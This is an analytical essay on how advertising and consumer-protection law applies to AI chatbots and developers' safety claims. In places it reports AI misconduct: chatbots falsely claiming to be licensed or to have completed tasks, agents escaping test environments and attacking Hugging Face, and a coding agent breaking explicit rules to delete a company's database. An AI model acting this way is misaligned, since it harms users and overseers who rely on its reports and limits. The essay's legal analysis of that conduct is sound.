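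In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), EPIC also objects on constitutional grounds. Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a ban on state AI laws, and EPIC argues that an agency cannot achieve the same result with a policy statement. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the statement.

Arnold & Porter suggest a better argument for the FTC. Courts can also override a state law that is an obstacle to a federal law's purpose, and Colorado's law might be such an obstacle if it pressures developers to make adjustments that are hard to explain fully to users. No court has ruled on this. The case for overriding Colorado's law still looks like the weakest part of the proposal, because making disclosure difficult is very different from requiring deception.

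### When a chatbot claims to be human or licensed

A chatbot's statement that it is human is always false, and the company knows this before release. The company may need a better model to prevent wrong answers about medicines, but to prevent this one it mainly needs to ask the chatbot in many different ways whether it is a person and correct it when it answers wrongly. A company that skipped this test would struggle to blame the limits of the technology.

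The deception test is also easy to apply here. The claim is express, so the FTC would presume it is material. That presumption makes sense because people may tell a human things they wouldn't tell software, or follow instructions from a doctor that they wouldn't follow from software. Context still matters, because a user who asks a chatbot to play a doctor in a story isn't misled when it does.

If a company names its chatbot "Dr Lee" and instructs it to present itself as a licensed psychologist, the claim is the company's own, as if it had printed the words on a label. The claim is harder to attribute when one user creates the character and another talks to it. In August 2025, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton began investigating Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, which both let users create characters, over chatbots that allegedly impersonated licensed mental health professionals and invented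 qualifications. The companies pointed to notices saying the characters were not real people or licensed professionals. Those notices contradicted what the characters allegedly told users, and in ordinary advertising a company can't rely on small print to reverse its headline.

Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI developers and deployers from using terms that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice. The ban covers a system's advertising and how it functions, so it applies to what a chatbot tells a patient in private. Another California law requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Laws like these should be safe from the FTC's pre-emption argument, because they require companies to stop misleading people.

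A chatbot can also report that it has booked a flight or tested some software when it hasn't. The company can't know in advance that such a report will be false, because the chatbot may usually have done the task. An isolated false report looks like a random error. But if a user believes the report, they won't book the flight themselves, and if the company advertises that its assistant "gets things done", frequent false reports would contradict that capability claim.

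This kind of error is often easy to prevent. The company could have ordinary software check for a booking reference before the chatbot says the booking succeeded. The FTC's exemption for technological limits doesn't specify how much effort a company must make before it can call an error unavoidable. A sensible rule would require more effort where a false statement is easy to catch and harmful to the user.

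### Whether "AI can make mistakes" is enough

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, has approached random errors differently, by asking whether the company warned its users about them. In June 2025 it began investigating the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which it suspected of failing to warn users clearly, immediately and intelligibly that its chatbot could produce inaccurate, misleading or invented information. Because DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings, the AGCM had closed the case by January 2026 without finding that the company had broken the law.

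The AGCM did not have to decide whether any particular answer was true. European consumer law can treat a company as misleading for omitting or obscuring information that the average consumer needs to make a decision, and the risk of hallucination is plausibly such information. The FTC, by contrast, would act on hallucinations only if a company misrepresented how likely they were. A duty to warn about hallucinations would probably survive an American free-speech challenge more easily than a duty to disclose ideology, because hardly anyone disputes that chatbots make things up.

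There are reasons to accept a general warning. Someone who sees "AI can make mistakes" under every answer can't reasonably treat each one as certain, and a company that sells a general chatbot can't measure its error rate on every subject a user might raise. But the warning has to state the risk. DeepSeek's English-language chat page has carried the line "AI-generated, for reference only", which identifies the text as AI-generated but leaves readers to infer that it may be false.

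Even a clear warning does little to help the user judge the answer about the two medicines. The user can't tell whether the chatbot is wrong once in a thousand answers or once in five, and a wrong answer may read as smoothly as a right one. Advice to check the answer helps only those who know how. The Claude Academy participants named a lack of subject expertise as the biggest barrier to checking. If the company also advertises "an expert in your pocket", the overall impression may still be that people can rely on the chatbot.

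A warning about mistakes doesn't protect users from steering either. It suggests that errors are accidental, so a user who notices that the chatbot keeps recommending one company's medicines may think it is chance. The warning also doesn't correct a chatbot's claim to be a pharmacist, since people already know that pharmacists can make mistakes.

A more specific warning would be more useful. If a company's tests show that its chatbot misses one in twelve dangerous drug combinations, the company could show that figure beside every answer about medicines and advise the user to ask a pharmacist. Users would soon ignore such warnings if every answer carried one, so the company should save them for subjects where errors are common or dangerous.

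## Who answers for what an AI system says

The company whose name is on a chatbot often did not make the model behind it. Suppose a pharmacy rents a model from a developer, gives it standing instructions and uses it to run a chatbot on its website. A customer asks about two medicines, and the chatbot wrongly answers that they are safe to take together. The developer, the pharmacy and the customer, who wrote the prompt, all contributed to that answer. Advertising law has long had to divide responsibility in similar cases, because one company may pay for an ad that a second company writes, a third publishes and a celebrity reads aloud.

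### What each party must know or control

An advertiser is responsible for its own ads even if it honestly believed them. For everyone else, responsibility depends mostly on what they knew and what they could have stopped. The American rules are roughly these:

| Party | When it is responsible for a misleading ad |
|---|---|
| Advertiser | Whatever it knew or intended |
| Advertising agency | If it helped create the ad and knew, or should have known, that it was misleading |
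| Endorser | If it knew, or should have known, that its statement was misleading, or if it hid a payment |
| Publisher | Seldom, if it only ran an ad that someone else wrote |
| Company that pays affiliates to bring in sales | If it knew of an affiliate's deception and either took part or had the authority to stop it and didn't |
| Company officer | If the officer had some knowledge of the deception and either took part or had authority over it |
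| Supplier of a tool that has honest uses | If it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use the tool to break the law |

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) draws the rules on affiliates, officers and tools from court decisions and the FTC's earlier positions.

The British code also puts the main responsibility on the advertiser, although agencies and publishers must follow it too. A company can be held responsible for words that somebody else chose. For example, the ASA held online pharmacies responsible for customers' social media posts that shared referral codes for weight-loss drugs, according to Osborne Clarke's *How influencer advertising can make the 'less healthy' food and drink advertising*.

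### The airline that blamed its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for about 1,630 Canadian dollars and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that its answer had linked to the correct policy.

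Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything there. The link did not excuse the airline, because customers had no reason to think that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

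The decision is sensible, but it settles less than its fame suggests. It came from a small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind other courts. Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care, whereas the airline's care would not have mattered under American deception law. Air Canada also didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked or provide the contract terms the airline relied on. So Rivers never had to decide how much testing would count as reasonable care, or whether a clear disclaimer in the contract could have protected the airline from liability. Nobody asked whether an outside supplier shared the blame.

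The reasoning also depends on the chatbot being on Air Canada's website. If Moffatt had asked a general chatbot the same question and received the same wrong answer, Air Canada would have made no statement.

### When an advertiser blames the tool

Companies also use AI to make their ads. In December 2022 a display ad showing a young model in an open pyjama top appeared on a gaming website. The clothing company Stripe & Stare had produced the ad with Google's automated tools. The ASA found it irresponsible and likely to cause serious offence, and held that the company was still primarily responsible for it, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin.

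In 2026, the ASA made this a general warning in *AI and Deepfakes*, which tells advertisers that they are responsible for any AI output they use in an ad and should check it first. The ruling concerned offence rather than a false claim, but the ASA applies the same code however an ad is made, so the excuse should also fail if the tool had invented a product feature. Holding the advertiser responsible is also fair, because someone at the company can check the finished ad before it runs.

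The word "primarily" leaves some room for other parties to share responsibility. The Advertising Association's voluntary *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026) also addresses agencies, media owners and technology providers. But the ASA did not hold Google responsible for the pyjama ad.

### Rytr and the fake reviews

The FTC tried to hold a toolmaker responsible in the Rytr case, part of Operation AI Comply. Rytr sold a subscription to more than 40 AI writing tools, including ones for emails, song lyrics and job descriptions. One tool, "Testimonial & Review", wrote product reviews from a few keywords or just a product's name. Customers could generate unlimited reviews for $29 a month.

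According to the complaint, the reviews contained specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, so they would almost certainly be false if the user published them. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. The National Law Review reports that the commissioners voted 3–2 in September 2024 to bring the case. Rytr settled, and the order, which became final that December, banned Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews.

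The FTC's case against Rytr relied on a doctrine called "means and instrumentalities", under which a company breaks the law by giving others the means to deceive the public. The FTC did not allege that Rytr had misled anyone itself. The doctrine goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The shops that bought the clothing knew the labels were false, but their customers did not, so the Court held the manufacturer responsible.

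Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, objected that a writing tool, unlike a false label, has honest uses, such as helping a customer draft a review. On the FTC's theory, he argued, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would break the law too. He accepted that a supplier of an ordinary product can be liable, but only if it knows or has reason to know that the recipient will use it to break the law. In a 1963 case, a court held the Waltham Watch Company liable for licensing its famous name to a clock seller and doing nothing when it knew that the seller was using the name to fool buyers. The complaint against Rytr did not identify any published reviews. In her dissenting statement, Holyoak (2024) also criticised the FTC's use of settlements to advance claims that a court would probably reject.

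Ferguson later became chairman, and under President Trump's AI Action Plan the FTC was to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the commissioners voted 2–0 to cancel the Rytr order, with the company's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* adopts most of the dissent. Under the order, the doctrine may apply in three situations: a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, the product is inherently deceptive, or the supplier knows or has reason to know that the customer will break the law. The commissioners found that the complaint fitted none of them. The users with thousands of reviews did not change this, because the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew what happened to the reviews.

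Around the same time, the FTC wrote to companies about its 2024 rule against fake reviews. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes this as a shift in enforcement focus from the technology to the people who publish fake reviews.

The commissioners were right that the evidence was thin, but the comparison with pencils is too generous to Rytr, because a pencil doesn't make up facts. If a user types only the name of a blender and gets a paragraph about how quiet it is, the false statement came from the software. An honest user can correct that draft, as Ferguson pointed out, but it's hard to imagine one correcting a thousand. The knowledge test could also reward a toolmaker for not looking at what its customers do. The words "reason to know" should limit that, but they seem to limit it less after this decision.

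Regulators may find it easier to act against a toolmaker's advertising than against the tool itself. In 2025 an ad for a Cosmos Oyun Yazilim app invited people to upload photos and generate videos of themselves kissing a celebrity. Lewis Silkin reports that the ASA, which cannot regulate the app, found the ad harmful and offensive. Similarly, an American company that advertised its software as a way to fill a shop's page with invented customers would find it hard to claim it had no reason to know that customers would use it that way.

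### When a seller has paid for the recommendation

Suppose a chatbot recommends a particular blender because the blender's maker paid the AI company. Both companies agreed to the deal, so neither can plead ignorance, but the user doesn't know about the payment.

The main rule is that people must be able to tell when something is an ad. The CAP Code requires ads to be "obviously identifiable", and British consumer law bans paid editorial content that doesn't make the payment clear. In the United States, it is deceptive to hide a payment that would affect how much weight people give a recommendation.

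These rules became much more relevant when OpenAI began testing ads in the free and cheapest versions of ChatGPT. It announced the tests on January 16, 2026, and they were running by early February, according to the Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*. By March it planned to extend them to all free and low-cost users in the United States. Snyder notes in *Advertising in AI Chatbots* that OpenAI's biggest competitors responded with Super Bowl commercials that presented ads as a threat to chatbots' integrity.

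OpenAI says it keeps ads separate from answers. ADMA's *ChatGPT AI ads versus AI recommendations* explains that a labelled ad appears alongside the conversation and that payment cannot influence what ChatGPT itself recommends. That is a specific promise, so the FTC could sue OpenAI if it were false.

Labelling may still be difficult. In *Advertising in ChatGPT*, the law firm Browne Jacobson thinks the key issue in Britain will be whether regulators believe the average consumer will recognise an ad as an ad. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, research for the ASA found that people struggle to tell influencers' ads from their ordinary posts, and that "Ad", "Paid Partnership" and "Commission Paid" were the clearest labels. A chatbot's ads could be even harder to recognise if it worked a paid product into personal advice.

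As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have ruled on an ad inside a chatbot, so most of the activity has been political. In January, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published a letter warning OpenAI that ads in a personal conversation would work differently from ads people come across while browsing. The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (Office of Representative Magaziner, 2026), a bill dated August, would bar companies from presenting sponsored content as the AI's own reasoning, or from instructing a chatbot to deny a commercial relationship when a user asks. It would also require them to keep an up-to-date register of every deal that influences their chatbots' content, and to let users ask whether a deal affected an answer.

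The register is the most useful part of the bill, because an investigator who reads one answer can't tell whether the chatbot chose the blender on merit. The bill would not settle who must hold evidence for claims the chatbot adds, such as that the blender is "the quietest on the market". The ASA's pharmacy rulings suggest that the seller could be responsible even though it never saw the claim. The AI company would have a weak case for treating itself as a mere publisher, since its own product generated the words.

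### Ferguson on AI agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as sending emails or running code, instead of just answering questions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, FTC Chair Ferguson rejected the idea that an agent can take the blame. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) describes the remarks as a message to businesses that use agents. Days later, a senior FTC official confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, according to BNN Bloomberg's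 *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

Ferguson relied on the FTC's existing powers and did not call for a new law. His remarks are one official's view, and no court has tested them.

The chairman's position on agents mostly fits with his decision to free Rytr. In Rytr's case, a person chose whether to publish a false review. When a company sends out an agent to deal with customers, no such person is involved, so there is nobody else to blame. In September 2024, within days of the Rytr dissent, Ferguson also wanted the FTC to act against a company that used AI to make a video misrepresenting its product (*Ferguson ICPEN Remarks*, 2024). Brinsa reaches a similar conclusion by comparing Rytr with DoNotPay, whose prosecution Ferguson supported because the company had made false claims of its own.

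The fit is worse when an agent does something nobody told it to do. Ferguson said that when AI companies have claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it following instructions. Brinsa describes an incident that complicates this. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude model, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small software company, in about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules PocketOS had given it, and it had found a digital key that let it delete the data. "Someone told the tool to do it" doesn't identify who was at fault, because the cloud provider, which didn't require confirmation of the deletion, PocketOS, Cursor's maker and Anthropic each controlled part of what happened.

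### Developer or deployer

The pharmacy in the first example would probably be liable to its customer, as Air Canada was. The developer's liability is much less clear, and the FTC's precedents support different answers.

In a 1999 case involving Shell Oil, the FTC held that the originator of a false statement is liable if it passes the statement on with reason to expect that consumers "may possibly be deceived". Every developer knows that its model will sometimes produce false statements, so a developer could easily be liable under that test. The same developer would almost certainly not be liable under the test in the Rytr decision, which is whether a supplier had reason to know that its customer would break the law. Which test applies depends on whether the developer originates what its model writes or just supplies a writing tool.

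The FTC leaned towards the second view when it noted that the complaint didn't accuse Rytr itself of creating deceptive marketing material, although its software wrote the reviews. But Rytr's users received a draft they could read and correct. Nobody at the pharmacy reads the chatbot's answer before the customer does, so there is less reason to treat the pharmacy as its only author.

A sensible rule would hold whoever could have prevented the error responsible. If the pharmacy told the chatbot to reassure worried customers, or gave it an outdated list of drug interactions, the pharmacy is at fault. If the model gets the same drug combination wrong for every business that uses it, the developer is better placed to find and fix the error. The FTC reasoned similarly about manufacturers in *Pfizer*. If the developer told pharmacies that the model was reliable on medicines, it also made a capability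 claim and needed evidence for it. If it warned them not to use the model for medical advice, the pharmacy bears most of the blame.

Any such division needs records of what each party did. Zweifel-Keegan expects Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails to become, in practice, a requirement that companies log who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. The pharmacy may have only the conversation and its own instructions, while the developer knows when it last changed the model. Their contract can specify who keeps those records and who compensates whom, but it doesn't bind the customer or the FTC.

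## Company statements about AI safety

Many AI developers publish a safety policy, which sets out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a technical report on how it performed in tests. Their executives also make safety pledges in interviews and at the White House. American consumer law can cover many of these statements, even though few of them look like ads, and the closest precedent is the privacy policy.

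### Broken privacy promises

In the 1990s, most American websites had no legal duty to tell visitors what they did with personal data. Many posted a privacy policy anyway, and the FTC treated these policies as claims made to consumers. A company that broke its own policy had therefore deceived people, even if no law required what it had promised. In the first such internet case, in 1998, the FTC alleged that GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, had passed members' details to outside marketers without the members' permission.

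In 2019 the FTC brought a similar case against Unrollme, a service for cancelling unwanted emails. Unrollme had told users it would not touch their personal messages, but it shared their purchase receipts with its parent company. A year later the FTC alleged that Zoom advertised end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could unlock customers' meetings. EPIC (2024) listed its own submissions on both cases in a complaint to the FTC about OpenAI.

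A safety policy on a developer's website is much like a privacy policy. Few customers read either, but in both the company tells the public how it behaves. The comparison is weaker when the safety policy mainly protects people other than the customer. A privacy policy helps customers decide whether to hand over their own data, while a promise to isolate experimental models does little for someone who pays for a chatbot.

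The FTC has also objected to companies that rewrite a promise after people have relied on it. In 2004 it alleged that Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, had loosened its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it had collected under the old one. A developer can presumably relax its safety policy for future models, but it would have a weak defense if it released a model in breach of the policy and then changed the wording.

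System cards are harder to classify because developers write them mainly for researchers. The FTC judges a message by its intended audience, so a card that experts understand correctly may not be deceptive even if other readers would misunderstand it. If the company copies a sentence from the card into a launch announcement, it is making the claim to the general public, and the FTC would judge it by how the public understands it.

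### Facts, forecasts and promises

Suppose a developer's safety page has these three sentences: "We test every model for dangerous abilities before release. We expect our safeguards to stop nearly all misuse of our next model. We will pause training if a model crosses our danger threshold."

The first sentence is a statement of present fact. To support it, the developer needs a test record for every model, dated before that model's release. The sentence probably also implies that the tests can find dangerous abilities, so the developer needs evidence of that too. A test that gives a model ten minutes for a task that takes hours would not be enough.

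A forecast like the second sentence can turn out wrong without being deceptive. But readers will assume that the developer believes it and has reasons to. The developer should therefore have evidence before publishing it, such as trials of the safeguards on its current model and grounds for thinking the next model will be similar. If its own security staff expected half of all attempts at misuse to succeed, the forecast was misleading from the start.

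The promise to pause implies that the developer intends to keep it and can. The developer should be able to produce a defined threshold, a way of detecting when a model crosses it, and the name of someone with authority to stop the training. Private fraud lawsuits over a broken promise usually depend on whether the company meant to keep the promise when it made it. The FTC can avoid that question if the promise is still on the website, because it is then a statement to each new customer about the company's current policy. A developer that has secretly abandoned its threshold but left the promise up is deceiving customers who subscribe afterward.

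### Whether safety affects what people buy

A false safety claim is deceptive only if it is material, which is easy to show when the claim is about the user's own safety. For example, a parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager will care whether it discourages self-harm.

Most of the state lawsuits over safety claims concern harms of this kind. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the suit's ten counts include deceptive acts and fraudulent misrepresentation. On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of claiming that ChatGPT is safe while it gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to commit suicide, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue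 OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. That reply is a comparative safety claim. NAD asked for evidence when the seller of a fall-detection system called its product "industry-leading", and parents have at least as much reason to expect evidence for OpenAI's claim.

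It is less clear that customers care how a developer contains models it has not released. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but a company could try to rebut the presumption by showing that subscribers choose a chatbot for its price and abilities. The best counterexample is environmental advertising, where the FTC pursues false claims about recycled content even though people who pay more for recycled paper get no better paper. Some people may choose an AI company on similar grounds, and a survey could test how many do. Business customers have a more selfish reason to care, since they may not want to connect their computers to a developer that can't control its own agents.

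### The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC began investigating the AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed the investigation that autumn. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the FTC is also investigating METR, which evaluates AI models for safety, and is reportedly looking at how companies control their agents and handle consumer data, and at incidents in which agents escaped their test environments.

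On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) quotes an FTC spokesperson confirming that the agency was looking for potential consumer protection violations. An unnamed source told Curi (*FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms*, 2026) that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The source added that the FTC planned to make executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations later.

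The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case. Incident reports would show what went wrong, but the agency also needs to know what the companies told customers. If a company advertised constant monitoring during a week when nobody was watching the agents, the advertisement and the incident reports together would be strong evidence of deception.

The FTC could instead argue that the companies' conduct was unfair, which doesn't depend on any statement. It would have to show that the conduct substantially injured consumers, that they could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that no benefit outweighed it. That may be difficult, because the best-known victim, Hugging Face, is another company, and most of OpenAI's customers probably noticed nothing.

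### The White House commitments

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a one-page accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes the approach as self-regulatory. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the signatories left open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

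Trump called the voluntary AI safety agreement "morally binding". It states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan nonetheless thinks the FTC can enforce it, presumably as it enforces privacy policies.

That view is plausible for the more concrete commitments. Whether a company has an external auditor or a board committee is a factual question. A promise of "robust" controls would be much harder to litigate, because the company could call almost any controls robust. A company could also argue that it made the pledge to the president, not to its customers. That argument would be much weaker if the company mentioned the accord on a product page or in a sales pitch.

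The FTC is more likely to sue to enforce the accord if the White House wants it to. Its chairman, Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, as Curi reports, and the president can now remove commissioners at will.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Much of the case is about dangerous conduct, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards "were misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public". The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards, including robust monitoring and secure test environments that its models could not break out of.

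The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. OpenAI also allegedly admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

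No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, the claim about monitoring is probably the easiest to disprove, because a company that watches its agents closely should not need the victim to tell it about an attack lasting two and a half days. The claim about secure test environments is harder to disprove, because one escape doesn't prove that a company lied about its security. More than 80 losses of control are better evidence, but their weight depends on how serious each one was, how many tests OpenAI ran, and how many of the incidents it knew about when it made its assurances.

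### California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk

California also has a law written for statements of this kind. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, how the developer manages that risk, and whether it complies with its framework. According to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, part of the ban also covers smaller developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind.

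*California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The law's ban on false claims about catastrophic risk might therefore cover a false claim about containing agents that can hack, but would not normally cover a false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers.

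Unlike ordinary deception law, SB 53 does not require the state to find a consumer whose purchase the statement might have affected. But it is more lenient in another respect, because legislators added an exemption for developers' statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that this limit applies to each violation and that the amount depends on severity. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

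In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early accusation under the law against OpenAI over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model was the first OpenAI placed in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. At that level, the company's framework called for special safeguards to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

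OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. It also said it had no definitive test for this kind of independence and relied on substitutes.

In an advertising case, the ambiguity would probably count against OpenAI, because the FTC holds a company responsible for any reasonable meaning of its words that is false. Under SB 53, OpenAI could argue that it read its own framework reasonably and in good faith. That defence might not be enough. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the good-faith exemption applies to the ban on false statements, but a developer can also owe a penalty for failing to follow its framework. The attorney general's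 office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed.

### Whether companies will promise less

If regulators punish broken promises, companies can protect themselves by making fewer of them. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban gives developers a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The public would then know less about the risks, and researchers would have fewer commitments to hold companies to.

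Some of that silence would do no harm. For example, customers are better off without a promise to pause training that the developer can't keep. Reassuring statements also carry more risk under deception law than warnings do. A developer that honestly warns that its model might help somebody plan an attack has misled nobody, and California's good-faith exemption should protect it even if it misjudged the risk.

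But companies have another reason to fear being candid, which is that their warnings can be used against them in court. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". The nonprofits agree with the warnings and use them to argue that the companies knew the danger. Cautious lawyers might well advise other chief executives not to publish such estimates.

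Legislators can answer part of the objection by making disclosure compulsory. In 2004, California began requiring commercial websites that collect Californians' personal data to post a privacy policy. SB 53 takes a similar approach to AI safety. It requires large developers to publish their risk assessments for new models, disclose whether outside evaluators took part, and describe what they did to follow their frameworks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A developer can meet these duties with a system card, but the duties still apply if it stops publishing one. Securities law also requires disclosure from companies that sell shares to the public. The nonprofits' complaint quotes a warning in Anthropic's share registration documents that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

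Compulsory disclosure doesn't make the promises stronger. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that under SB 53 a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. A developer can comply with a vague plan, and many privacy policies became long and vague in the same way. SB 53 also requires developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but California's public records law exempts these summaries from disclosure, so customers can't read them. Specific facts are harder to make vague, so the state could instead require developers to publish how many times they lost control of an agent during testing, with a fixed definition of what counts as losing control.

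## How misleading claims are found

Evolv's customers could read the longer report on its weapons scanners only because somebody sent it to IPVM by mistake. Regulators need more dependable ways to find misleading claims than accidental disclosure. They and the industry check some ads before publication, take complaints, and increasingly search for breaches themselves. All of these methods work best on claims that look wrong to the reader, but a chatbot's wrong answer often looks exactly like a right one.

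### Checks before an ad runs

British television has the strictest checks. A body called Clearcast approves TV ads before broadcast, in stages that Clearcast's *Clearance Process* sets out:

1. Before filming, the advertiser uploads a script and the evidence for its claims. Clearcast approves the script or asks for changes within about three working days. It may send an advanced scientific or technical claim to a consultant, which takes longer.
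2. The advertiser can then send a rough cut of the film. Staff watch it at a daily meeting and check that any small print is large enough, and on screen long enough, to read. This stage is optional.
3. Clearcast checks the finished commercial, and broadcasters can see whether it passed.

A company that wanted to advertise a "98% accurate" AI detector on television would have to show its tests before filming the ad. Broadcasters have good reason to care about clearance because Ofcom can fine them or take away their licence for serious or repeated breaches of BCAP's code.

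Few cleared ads are later found to break the rules. In 2025 the ASA upheld complaints in 15 rulings on TV ads, equal to 0.03% of the ads Clearcast had seen the year before, according to the ASA's *Consistency with Clearance Centres 2025 Review*. Clearcast's actual error rate may be higher, because the ASA published only 21 TV rulings that year and the thousands of other ads may include misleading ones that nobody reported. When the ASA disagreed with Clearcast, it usually found the ad misleading rather than harmful, offensive or short of evidence. Reviewers can check a claim against test results, but they have to guess what viewers will infer from the ad.

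Outside broadcasting, most checks are voluntary. An advertiser can send a planned ad to CAP's Copy Advice team, which says whether the ad is likely to comply. ASA and CAP report that the team answered 4,343 such queries in 2025. Many more businesses just read CAP's guidance online. The advice is not binding, and an advertiser who follows it can still lose a case, according to the ASA's *Non-broadcast Complaint Handling Procedures*.

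The FTC tried a cheaper kind of screening for American weight-loss ads. It had brought more than 100 cases against false or misleading ads over about a decade, but such ads kept appearing. In November 2002 it asked ten scientists to assess the ads' typical claims. Staff used their answers to list seven claims that could not be true of any non-prescription pill, patch or cream. One was that users could lose two pounds or more a week, for at least a month, without eating less or exercising more. The FTC then asked broadcasters and publishers to refuse ads that made any of these claims.

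The FTC's *2004 Weight-Loss Advertising Survey* (2005) compared ads from before and after the campaign. In 2001, 48 of 98 ads (49%) made at least one of the seven claims, compared with 45 of 293 (15%) in 2004. The claim about two pounds a week fell from 43% of ads to 5%. In a group of women's magazines, the number of different weight-loss ads rose from 13 to 34, while the number making at least one of the seven claims fell from six to five.

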